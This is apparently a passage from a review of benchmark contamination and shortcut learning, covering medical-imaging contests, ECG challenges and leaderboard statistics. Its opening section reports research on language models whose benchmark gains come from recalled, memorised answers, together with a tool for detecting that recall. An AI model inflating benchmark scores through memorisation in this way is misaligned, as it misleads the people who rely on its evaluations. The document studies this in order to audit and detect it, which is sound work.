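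They then measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\text{PPL} = \left(p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after reading the question and the earlier tokens of the answer.

As the model trained with incorrect rewards, its perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 questions fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. It was getting worse at predicting mathematical text in general but better at producing these particular answers. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

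To find where this happens, Yan and colleagues copied internal signals from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20 as the place where retrieval of an answer starts, and to the next two layers as the place where the model adapts to it. As a test, they put the original weights back into parts of the trained model. They used questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, and these are its accuracies in per cent:

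| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| After training with spurious rewards | 98 | 88 |
| Same, with original weights in layers 18–20 | 86 | 72 |
| Same, with original weights in layers 21–22 | 92 | 78 |
| Original model | 78 | 50 |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, but hardly affected questions that the model could already answer. In the corresponding test on the clean LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers restored. These layers therefore seem to matter specifically for contaminated questions, although they don't account for the whole effect.

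Yan and colleagues selected questions that the original model had got wrong, but in the last row of the table the same model answers 78% of the MATH-500 ones correctly. Many of the earlier errors were apparently due to chance rather than inability, so "wrong before, right after" is weak evidence that a question leaked.

Yan and colleagues also built a tool that an auditor could use. A simple classifier uses the activity in layer 19 to estimate whether the model is about to recall an answer. If the estimate is high, the tool weakens 50 of the neurons involved. On 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer only during the training, the tool was triggered 79 times and the model answered 19 fewer questions correctly. The tool was never triggered on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which are newer.

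The model still gave the other 109 answers, either because it could reach them in another way or because the tool missed some of the memory. The tool also requires access to the model's weights, and the evidence for this mechanism comes from one family of models. Competitors don't normally train with random rewards, but the experiment shows that a large gain on a public benchmark can come from training that taught the model nothing about the subject.

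### Consistency on easy questions

Current models can score very highly on a test and still fail on close variants of its questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

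Much of this gap can be explained by errors compounding over repeated answers, without any benchmark tuning. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. A model with a low error rate whose errors cluster on certain questions would therefore be expected to have a consistency score of about 86%, even if it had memorised no answers.

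The exam isn't designed to test for tuning either. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions to start each family, so the models had no public original to memorise, and the exam doesn't compare familiar versions with unfamiliar ones. They also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, failed it at least once in four tries. This selection makes failures more common than they would be on easy questions in general.

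The pattern of errors points more to a shared limit in how models process images than to one developer's tuning to a particular benchmark. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found similar weaknesses across current models. Counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall scores rose, and in an earlier round of testing, models from different companies all failed the same 62% of the counting questions.

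Benchmarks may still have contributed indirectly. Kelly and colleagues blame the way researchers usually evaluate models, which rewards solving hard problems at least once and hides unreliability on easy ones. Developers who follow such scores have little reason to work on easy tasks like counting mugs. But this explanation is about what developers neglected, and testing it would require comparing models whose developers had different targets. The exam could eventually test for tuning more directly, because about 20% of its questions are public and the rest are hidden. If future models improve much more on the public questions than on the hidden ones, contamination or tuning would be the likely explanation.

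## Medical competition models: what they use and how they fare elsewhere

Most of the experiments so far isolate one technique, but winning entries combine several. In medicine, an entry that does well on a contest's data may later be used on patients from another hospital. The most detailed study of which features such a model uses is an audit of skin-cancer classifiers, one of which the auditors built to resemble a contest winner. Studies of chest X-ray and heart-recording contests tested more entries on new patients, but they mostly measured accuracy, so it is harder to tell why the entries succeeded or failed.

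### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers on distinguishing melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), revised the account and added more tests.

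Four of the classifiers already existed. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, ModelDerm 2018 is an academic model (a later version is approved for use in Europe), and Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps. The auditors built the fifth to mimic the winning model from the 2020 SIIM-ISIC melanoma contest on Kaggle. The winning model averages the predictions of 90 networks, each applied to eight flipped and rotated copies of the image, so one diagnosis takes 720 predictions.

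Auditing the original would have taken too much computation, so DeGrave and colleagues retrained three EfficientNets at a lower resolution. They used the winner's training data, augmentation and settings, and kept its eight copies of each image at test time, so the smaller model makes 24 predictions per diagnosis. Its AUC in cross-validation was 0.966, compared with 0.985 for the original. They built it to study common score-raising techniques, not to determine how the original winner works.

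The audit used counterfactual images. For each classifier and each type of image, the researchers trained a generator, a network that takes a picture and a target score and returns an altered picture. Its training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{real}} + 3L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{score}}.$$

The first term is small when a second network can't distinguish the altered pictures from real ones, the second when the generator can turn an altered picture back into the original, and the third when the classifier gives the altered picture the target score. The third term pushes the generator toward changes that affect the classifier's score, while the other two keep the changes realistic and limited. Each original then yields a "benign" version with a target score of 0.05 and a "malignant" version with a target of 0.95.

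Earlier generators of this kind could mislead an auditor by changing features that the classifier did not rely on. DeGrave and colleagues showed this by adding a red dot to every melanoma in a generator's training images. The classifier had never seen such dots and was unlikely to depend on them, but the older design still changed them because they appeared with melanomas in the generator's training data. The revised design did not change them.

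Two dermatologists compared the pairs without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was meant to look malignant. They chose the picture that looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they could see. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and after that they could also pick from a list based on those descriptions. Using their own words let them report cues the researchers hadn't thought of.

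The comparison used the same 192 original images for all five classifiers. Of these, 100 were dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 92 were clinical photographs from ordinary cameras. An original qualified only if its altered versions looked free of flaws and fell on opposite sides of every classifier's decision threshold. That makes the comparison fair but leaves out images the generators handled badly.

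### What the competition-style model used

The competition-style model was trained only on dermoscopic images, yet it was the most accurate of the five on clinical photographs. It outperformed DeepDerm even though DeepDerm's training data overlapped with the test photographs. This combination of techniques and data therefore produced a model that performed relatively well on an unfamiliar type of image.

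All five classifiers did poorly on DDI, a set of 282 clinical images from Stanford. Of the three test sets, only DDI certainly didn't overlap with any classifier's training data, because its images became public after the auditors had obtained the classifiers. DDI also includes more dark skin and rare conditions, and most of its lesions had looked worrying enough to need a biopsy. The classifiers may have done poorly because they relied on shortcuts that failed on DDI, or because the cases were harder.

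Many of the features the competition-style model used were medically sensible. The most common difference within its pairs was a darker lesion in the "malignant" version. The other classifiers showed the same pattern, except that ModelDerm didn't link darker lesions with melanoma on dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never trained on. The competition-style model also responded to the number of colours in a lesion. The blue-white veil, a hazy patch that dermatologists recognise as a sign of melanoma, was more prominent in its pairs than in any other classifier's.

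But the model also responded to the rest of the picture. The dermatologists noted a difference in how pink the background was in 42% of its dermoscopic pairs, the highest figure for any of the five models. In clinical photographs, its "malignant" versions often had darker skin around the lesion, and the dermatologists recorded differences in overall darkness and cooler colours. The pink tint usually covered the whole image evenly, which suggests lighting or camera settings rather than inflamed skin. DeGrave and colleagues consider reliance on such differences almost certainly undesirable.

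They tested the effect of tint directly by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recording each classifier's output. The results confirmed that colour affected the outputs, but in different directions for different classifiers. Making an image pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. DeepDerm had the largest average change in output, a fall of 0.17, so the 42% figure doesn't show that the competition-style model depended most strongly on tint.

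Fine comparisons between the audit's percentages are unreliable, partly because how often a difference appears also depends on what a generator draws easily and what a dermatologist notices. DeGrave reports in the thesis that the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a cue mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. The audit therefore gives good evidence that the competition-style model responds to tint, but weak evidence that it does so more than the other models.

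The darker surrounding skin is harder to interpret, because a generator can make skin look darker by changing either the skin tone or the lighting. DeGrave tried to separate the two by changing the brightness of clinical photographs in three ways, but the methods led to different conclusions. Either cause would be worrying, because a model that treats dark skin as a sign of cancer could raise more false alarms for people with dark skin, and a model that responds to lighting could also treat them differently, since cameras often render dark skin less accurately.

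Brown spots on the skin around a lesion can be a sign of sun damage, and they influenced several of the classifiers. Established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma don't include these spots, but DeGrave cites a later study in which melanomas had sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles did. A cue outside the lesion may therefore carry real medical information even if it looks like a shortcut, whereas a camera's colour setting presumably doesn't.

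The classifier Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers diagnosed real images more accurately, including the competition-style model on clinical photographs.

### Separating the techniques from the training data

The audit can't show whether ensembling, TTA or the training recipe caused any of these dependencies, because it didn't test a version of the competition-style model without these techniques. Comparisons with the other four classifiers can't isolate the cause either, since those models also differ in architecture and training data.

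The response to dark skin may instead be due to the training data. According to the preprint, the competition-style model was trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave's thesis omits that remark but describes the ISIC images in the audit as mostly showing light skin. A network trained on few or no images of dark skin could misjudge it whatever training recipe was used.

The earlier results on averaging do suggest why the techniques might fail to remove a colour cue. All eight copies of a picture have the same tint, and the three networks share their training images and belong to the same family, so they may well have learned similar responses to colour. Neither point is a measurement of this model, but researchers could test both by comparing versions that differ in one respect:

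| Comparison | Cause it isolates | New training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each EfficientNet alone and the average of all three | Ensembling | No |
| The original image alone and the average of eight copies | TTA | No |
| The same networks with and without the winner's augmentation | Training recipe | Yes |
| The same networks with light skin only and with varied skin | Training data | Yes |

DeGrave and colleagues have released the retrained networks, so other researchers could make the first two comparisons now. They could test each version with the same colour shift, without a new generator. This would show whether a shift towards pink moves all three networks' outputs in the same direction, which matters because averaging can't cancel a response they share.

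The last two comparisons would need several training runs per version, since networks trained the same way can differ by chance. The skin-tone comparison would also need the same number of images and the same mix of diagnoses in both training sets. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of varied skin tones could come from extra melanomas in the training set.

### Chest X-ray models at another hospital

CheXpert, a contest based on chest X-rays from Stanford, required teams to submit working code, so researchers can rerun the entries on new images. In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this with the top ten models available in November 2019, when the leaderboard had 94 entries. All ten were ensembles of 8 to 32 members.

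Without any further training, the ten models had a mean AUC of 0.897 on 420 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), compared with 0.924 on the contest's own test. Hsieh and colleagues found a much larger drop, about 0.2, when they tested their X-ray ensemble on other collections. Since both studies used ensembles, averaging alone can't explain the difference. The two studies covered different conditions, and *CheXpedition* used labels that an earlier study had made for the NIH images, so mismatched labels may have lowered the CheXpert models' scores by less.

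A fall in accuracy can also mean that the new X-rays are harder to read. Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, addressed this by comparing eight contest models with radiologists on both sets. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth:

| Condition | Radiologists, Stanford | Models, Stanford | Radiologists, NIH | Models, NIH |
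|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five conditions | 0.568 | 0.570 | 0.537 | 0.578 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.566 | 0.643 | 0.492 | 0.517 |
| Consolidation | 0.359 | 0.336 | 0.455 | 0.551 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.671 | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.673 |

On the NIH X-rays, none of the eight models did significantly worse than the radiologists on average, and five did significantly better. For enlarged hearts, the models' score fell by 0.126 and the radiologists' by 0.074. Because the radiologists also did worse, the models' decline may not be entirely a failure to generalise, but harder images may explain only part of it, since the models' score fell further. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the models went from slightly behind the radiologists to well ahead. Different radiologists read the two sets, so some of these changes may reflect differences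 between them.

Both studies also tested models on phone photographs of X-rays displayed on a computer screen. The ten models' mean AUC fell only from 0.924 to 0.916. In *CheXternal*, the eight models' mean correlation fell from 0.570 to 0.534, and three of them did significantly worse than radiologists who had seen the original X-rays. These tests show how models handle glare, blur and camera angle, but little about whether they rely on hospital shortcuts, because a photograph still shows whatever marks the hospital left on the X-ray.

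A harder test involved tuberculosis, which the models hadn't been trained to label. Rajpurkar and colleagues used each model's score for consolidation, a common sign of tuberculosis on X-rays, as its score for the disease. The ten models had a mean AUC of 0.851 on collections from Shenzhen in China and Montgomery County in the United States. A model's average AUC across the five contest conditions accounted for 78% of the variation in its tuberculosis results, while its AUC for consolidation alone accounted for 1%. Among these models, higher overall scores went with better performance on the new task, but ten models from the top of one leaderboard are a small and narrow sample.

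Rajpurkar and colleagues conclude from attribution maps in *CheXpedition* that the model had learned clinically relevant information "and not confounders". The evidence doesn't support that conclusion for the contest entries, because the maps came from Stanford's baseline model rather than the ten leading models. The systematic part of the analysis also covered only 73 X-rays on which the baseline had misjudged consolidation, so it would miss a shortcut that led to correct answers.

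DeGrave also learned little from attribution maps in the skin-cancer audit. Three mapping methods showed only that the competition-style model might be using the lesion. Counterfactual images of the same lesions suggested that the model was responding to several pigment colours, redness and the blue-white veil.

Good results at a second hospital don't rule out shortcuts either, because some shortcuts exist at both. In one example from DeGrave's thesis, models for detecting collapsed lungs relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Other hospitals use drains too, so a model could pass an external test and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

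### Unstable rankings in a lung-cancer contest

In the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a Kaggle contest, teams competed to detect lung cancer in CT scans. In *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images*, researchers obtained the code of all the prize-winning entries and compared performance on the contest's public test set of 198 cases and its final test set of 506. The top ten teams' rankings on the two sets had a rank correlation of only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order. With ten teams, a correlation of that size is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

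The contest's metric may have added to the instability. For $N$ patients, log loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right],$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of cancer and $y_i$ is 1 for a patient with cancer and 0 otherwise. Giving a cancer patient a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the sum, while giving the same patient 40% adds 0.9. On the public set, one such confident error raises the average by 0.023, enough to matter if the leading scores are close.

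This comparison stays within the contest, so it measures the stability of the ranking, not accuracy at other hospitals. Still, it suggests that a different team might have won with another sample of patients, so it is risky to credit the win to the winner's techniques. The researchers also packaged code from the contest so that others can run it, which makes testing at other hospitals easier.

### The Chagas challenge

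Results carried over much less well in the 2025 PhysioNet Challenge, an annual contest on medical data. Chagas disease is a parasitic infection, found mainly in Latin America, that can damage the heart years after a person catches it. Blood tests can detect it, but testing capacity is limited. In the challenge, 111 teams wrote programs to pick out likely cases from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which were roughly ten-second recordings of the heart's electrical activity (Reyna, Saghafi and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of Chagas disease from the ECG*).

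A program's score was the share of infected people who appeared among the 5% it ranked as most likely to be infected. Random ranking scores 0.05. The organisers tested the entries on three hidden Brazilian datasets and also tried some models of their own choosing:

| Model | REDS-II | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median entry | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| Winning entry | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 |
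| Average of the ten best entries' outputs | 0.389 | 0.351 | 0.146 |
| ECGFounder with an added classifier | 0.314 | 0.283 | 0.129 |
| Baseline from before the contest | 0.114 | 0.089 | 0.118 |

Tuning to the validation feedback doesn't seem to explain why scores fell on ELSA-Brasil. Teams could test up to ten official entries on a validation set made from part of REDS-II. The median score was 0.279 on that set and almost the same on the part of REDS-II that the organisers had held back. On ELSA-Brasil, the median was 64% lower than on the validation set.

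The winning entry's advantage over the older baseline, an ensemble of 15 networks, nearly disappeared on ELSA-Brasil. On REDS-II, the winner found about four times as many infected people as the baseline did. On ELSA-Brasil, which Reyna and colleagues consider the dataset most like a national screening campaign, the winner found 35 of about 280 infected people and the baseline found 33.

Reyna and colleagues argue that averaging the ten best entries made predictions more robust. The averaged model found 41 infected people in ELSA-Brasil, six more than the winner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The seventh-placed entry alone found 46. The averaged model's score also fell by 62% between REDS-II and ELSA-Brasil, so most of the drop remained even with ensembling. The organisers chose the model's members by their test scores, so its results are somewhat inflated.

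### Prevalence, labels and data source in the Chagas results

The organisers equalised infection rates across the three hidden sets, so different rates can't explain the fall. In the original data, 53% of REDS-II recordings and 28% of SaMi-Trop 3 recordings came from infected people, compared with 2% in ELSA-Brasil. The organisers added slightly altered copies of uninfected people's recordings until all three sets had a rate of about 2%. Without this step, the scores would not have been comparable, because if 53% of people are infected, the top 5% of a ranking can include at most about 9% of them.

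The copying makes REDS-II less varied than its size suggests. By the organisers' counts, each uninfected recording appears about 55 times on average. If the few uninfected people happened to be easy to tell from infected ones, every team's score would be too high. But SaMi-Trop 3 started with about three times as many uninfected recordings, and teams also scored far higher on it than on ELSA-Brasil.

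Label quality is also an unlikely explanation, since the labels in all three hidden sets came from blood tests. The training labels were less reliable. Most came from CODE-15%, a large Brazilian collection in which patients reported their own infection status, and the organisers assumed that everyone in PTB-XL, a German collection, was uninfected. Errors in these labels could have lowered scores, but there is no obvious reason they would do so mainly on ELSA-Brasil.

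However, people with the same blood-test result can have very different ECGs. ELSA-Brasil consists largely of people without symptoms, which Reyna and colleagues cite when they discuss the low scores. The training positives with the most reliable labels, from the SaMi-Trop collection, all had heart disease caused by Chagas. A model that learned to detect heart damage from them would miss infected people whose hearts were still healthy. Heart damage is a core feature rather than a shortcut, but it is absent or faint in early infection.

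The results for ECGFounder, a network trained on a large collection of ECGs to recognise general heart problems, support this explanation. Reyna and colleagues left the network unchanged and fed its scores for 150 diagnostic categories into a classifier that predicts Chagas disease. The most influential categories included pacemaker patterns, very slow rhythms and blocked electrical conduction, which fit the known effects of Chagas on the heart. The classifier's score still fell from 0.314 on REDS-II to 0.129 on ELSA-Brasil. This isn't proof, because the 150 diagnostic scores might still contain traces of the recording equipment.

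The data source is the least settled of the possible explanations. It was a good shortcut in the training data because all SaMi-Trop patients were infected, about 2% of CODE-15% patients were, and all PTB-XL patients were assumed to be uninfected. SaMi-Trop supplied about a fifth of the positive training labels, so a network could get those right by recognising the collection, without learning anything about the disease.

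The organisers trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to identify a recording's source from the strength of its different frequencies, and it distinguished the six datasets well. Some of the most useful frequencies were near 60 and 120 Hz, where mains electricity leaves interference. To make the source less useful as a shortcut, the organisers varied the noise, filtering and sampling rate of the hidden recordings. They also equalised the infection rates across the hidden datasets, so recognising which one a recording came from gave no clue to whether the person was infected.

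A subtler version of the shortcut could still have affected the results. If the equipment or something else made infected people's REDS-II recordings more like SaMi-Trop recordings than uninfected people's were, a network could have used that resemblance to score well on REDS-II and then lost the advantage on ELSA-Brasil. Reyna and colleagues didn't test for this, but they note that very few teams tried to account for differences between the data sources.

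The organisers have the teams' code and the hidden data, so they could test both explanations. They could filter out the mains frequencies and rerun the entries. If scores then fell on REDS-II but not on ELSA-Brasil, the shortcut would be a likely cause. They could also rescore REDS-II using only infected people with normal ECGs. A median near 0.10 would suggest that milder disease explains most of the fall. Reyna and colleagues report that ECG-based models did worse on infected people with normal ECGs, so milder disease is currently the better-supported explanation.

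## Whether ranking by score favours models that use shortcuts

Retests of medical contests mostly cover the leading entries, so they can't show whether ranking by score tends to pick models that use shortcuts. Critics of leaderboards often say that it does, and also that competitors overfit the test set and that winners are partly lucky. Each of these claims could be true without the others. The evidence suggests that serious overfitting is rare and that luck often decides the order of the top entries. Models with higher scores are usually more accurate on other data too, but there are exceptions, and one of the clearest involves hospitals.

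### How the higher score can belong to the worse model

Suppose two teams enter a contest to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital. One team's model uses only the lungs and is right on 92% of X-rays from any hospital. The other team's model also uses a mark left by a portable scanner, which this hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients. The second model ranks first because it scores 94% on the contest's test, but it scores 80% at a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

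Neither team has seen the test answers, and the result isn't due to chance. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 2.1 percentage points on a test of 300 X-rays, so the lungs-only model would still score higher about one time in six. With 3,000 X-rays, the standard error falls to 0.66 points, and the lungs-only model would score higher about once in 800 times. Enlarging the test set, the usual remedy for overfitting and luck, therefore makes the leaderboard more likely to rank the worse model first.

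The example assumes that using the mark raises the score above what a model can reach from the lungs alone. If models can reach 94% with or without the mark, the ranking doesn't distinguish between them. The example also assumes that the entries differ in how much they use the mark, because the ranking can't favour models that use it if they all use it equally.

### Overfitting the test set

Every leaderboard score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a competitor can combine this information across many submissions. In a contest with yes-or-no labels and 4,000 examples behind the public leaderboard, random guesses get about 50% right, though chance typically moves the score by 0.8 points in either direction. A competitor could submit 700 sets of random guesses, keep the 350 or so that score above 50%, and take a majority vote among them on each example. The kept sets would average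 about 50.6% on the public examples, and the majority vote would score about 59% on them.

The competitor has climbed the public leaderboard without looking at any of the inputs. On the private examples the vote is still right only half the time, because the scores contained no information about them. For $k$ submissions and $n$ public examples, the expected public score is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2} + 0.23\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

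as long as $k$ is well below $n$, so a test set four times as large halves the gain. Real competitors don't submit random guesses, but they do keep the changes that raise their public score, which can exploit the same leak.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the public and private scores of submissions to 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If competitors were overfitting, public scores would keep rising while private scores stalled. In most contests the two rose together, and even among the best tenth of submissions, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one point of accuracy. The most popular contest scored by accuracy had more than 35,000 submissions and showed no large overfitting effect.

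Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had noticeably larger gaps between public and private scores. In one of them, the organisers had drawn the public and private examples differently. Three had fewer than 210 examples in one part of the test, and the fifth had recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. A stricter statistical test found more differences between public and private scores than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a trivial difference is detectable.

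The method uses private scores as an uncontaminated measure of performance, but these contests released the private inputs, so competitors could have pseudo-labelled them. Roelofs and colleagues assume that this rarely had a large effect.

Their result is reassuring about overfitting but has little bearing on shortcuts. Kaggle normally splits the test data at random, so a scanner mark that raises a model's score on the public part raises it about as much on the private part. A model that relies on the mark would therefore pass their check. They suggest that differences between the test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than reuse of the test set.

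### How much of a win is luck

A large field of competitors can produce a misleading winner even if each team submits only once. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *AI competitions don't produce useful models*, compares a contest to coin-flipping. If 100 people each flip a fair coin ten times, about five of them will get at least eight heads by luck, and at least one almost certainly will.

The same arithmetic applies to a test set. Suppose 100 models would each be right on 90% of future patients, and the organiser tests them on 3,000 images. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/3000}$, or 0.55 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest will on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winner will score about 91.4% even though it is no better than the others. Real entries get many of the same images wrong, which keeps their scores closer together than this.

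Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, applies the argument to a contest on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays. It had 351 teams and, by a generous count, 3,200 test cases. The winner beat the runner-up by 0.0014 on an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1, and won $30,000 while the runner-up won nothing. He calculates that the organisers would have needed 920,000 cases to show that the winner was really better, or 2.6 million after allowing for 500 submitted models.

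He later added a disclaimer that these statistics are wrong and only illustrate the idea. Simple sample-size formulas assume the two models were tested on different patients, which overstates how many images are needed to tell them apart. If two entries scored 90.2% and 90.0% on separate sets of images, each set would need about 180,000 images for the gap to equal two standard errors. When both models see the same images, the gap depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. If that happens on 4% of the images, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.04/n}$, and 40,000 images are enough.

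Most medical contests have far fewer than even 40,000, so the argument holds for entries with nearly equal scores. But it doesn't show that the whole ranking is noise. Oakden-Rayner calculates that in a pneumonia contest run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which had about 350 entries, the winner was significantly better than the entries from 30th place down.

He goes too far when he suggests that progress on ImageNet in the mid-2010s was just overfitting by the crowd. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared 219 ImageNet models on the original test and on a later one that other researchers built by the same procedure. Accuracy on the old images predicted accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$, where 1 is a perfect fit). If the leading models had merely been lucky on the old images, they would have lost their lead on the new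 ones.

Chance can decide which of several models with nearly equal scores ranks first. Those models may use different evidence, but chance alone doesn't favour the ones that use shortcuts.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data. The researchers trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. ImageNet accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ImageNet accuracy gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

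Extensive pretraining didn't remove the problem. Thirty fine-tuned versions of a larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images, had the same 0.1-point spread on ImageNet but a 1.9-point spread on low-contrast images. D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, and these differed more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten networks for skin conditions varied in accuracy on one skin type somewhat more than chance would explain, though the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

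They distinguish these ties from cases in which using the shortcut really does raise the score. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around a mole that they think is cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that isn't in the photograph. A model therefore has to use the ink to get the best possible score on such photographs. Ranking by score then favours models that use the shortcut, as it did with the two X-ray models. When models are tied, the ranking doesn't favour any of them, and an organiser could choose the most robust one with almost no loss of accuracy.

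### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Miller and colleagues found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also did better out of distribution. If ranking by score usually favoured harmful shortcuts, these models would often have done worse. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbours to large CNNs and transformers, and tested them on both kinds of data. They rescaled the accuracies to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, then fitted a straight line relating the two.

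For satellite images, where the new data came from later years and the score was accuracy in the worst-performing region, $R^2$ was 0.98. For wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, it was 0.88 among networks pretrained on ImageNet and 0.54 among networks trained from scratch. On most of the datasets, changing the amount of training data, the length of training or the regularisation only moved models along the line. Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison of recipes for a single architecture is consistent with these results.

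The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the out-of-distribution images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Heavy augmentation narrowed this range considerably but didn't eliminate it.

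Even the strong correlations are limited evidence about the top of a leaderboard, because they cover models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, while leading entries may be a fraction of a point apart. Accuracy is a weaker predictor among models with similar scores, as with the 50 ResNet-50s. Several of the datasets were also close copies of the original test, so most shortcuts in the original would still work on them.

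Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* and found that accuracy on familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one can move in opposite directions. They took ten pretrained networks and repeatedly retrained the output layer of each, for between one and ten epochs. In nearly every case, the versions with slightly higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern became obvious when they added a method that pushes models to use different features. As accuracy on familiar hospitals rose, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

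Such conflicts also appeared, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets, this time with ordinary training methods. On the waterbird photographs, the epoch with the best in-distribution score was a poor choice for out-of-distribution accuracy. A competitor who saves the model whenever the validation score peaks would routinely make that choice.

Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies missed the pattern. When they kept only models trained for ten epochs and plotted all the pretrained networks together, the trend disappeared from their own data. Some studies had also kept only models with top in-distribution scores. This excludes exactly the models whose robustness comes with a lower score, much as a leaderboard does.

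Their theorem shows that the conflict can arise even in a linear model. For a small case, let the quantity to predict be $y = c + e$, where $c$ is the core feature and $e$ is noise with variance 1. Let the shortcut be $s = y + u$, where the noise $u$ also has variance 1 in the training data. A model that predicts $y$ from $c$ alone has a mean squared error of 1. The best combination of both features is $(c+s)/2$, and its error is

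$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - \frac{c+s}{2}\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{e-u}{2}\right)^2\right] = \frac{1 + \text{Var}(u)}{4},$$

which equals 0.5 on data like the training set. If the variance of $u$ rises to 9 at another hospital, the error rises to 2.5, while the model that uses only $c$ still has an error of 1.

Teney and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how common such conflicts are in practice. On Camelyon17, the ordinarily trained models differed very little in in-distribution accuracy, and few competitors would submit the deliberately diverse ones. The 2026 study *One Model, Many Behaviors* examined a different ability, detecting unfamiliar images, but also found that this ability improved with accuracy at first and then declined slightly.

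### Reliance on backgrounds

Accuracy on new data is only indirect evidence about shortcuts. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much networks rely on one shortcut, the background of a photograph. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, of either the same broad class or a random one. The difference in accuracy between the two shows how much a network depends on a matching background. They also covered the object with strips of background and tested whether networks could still name the class, which guessing would get right 11% of the time.

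These are the results for five networks trained on ImageNet, in per cent (the loss is in percentage points):

| ImageNet accuracy | Matching background | Random background | Loss | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| 77.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 77.6 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| 78.5 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| 80.0 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 | 20.6 |

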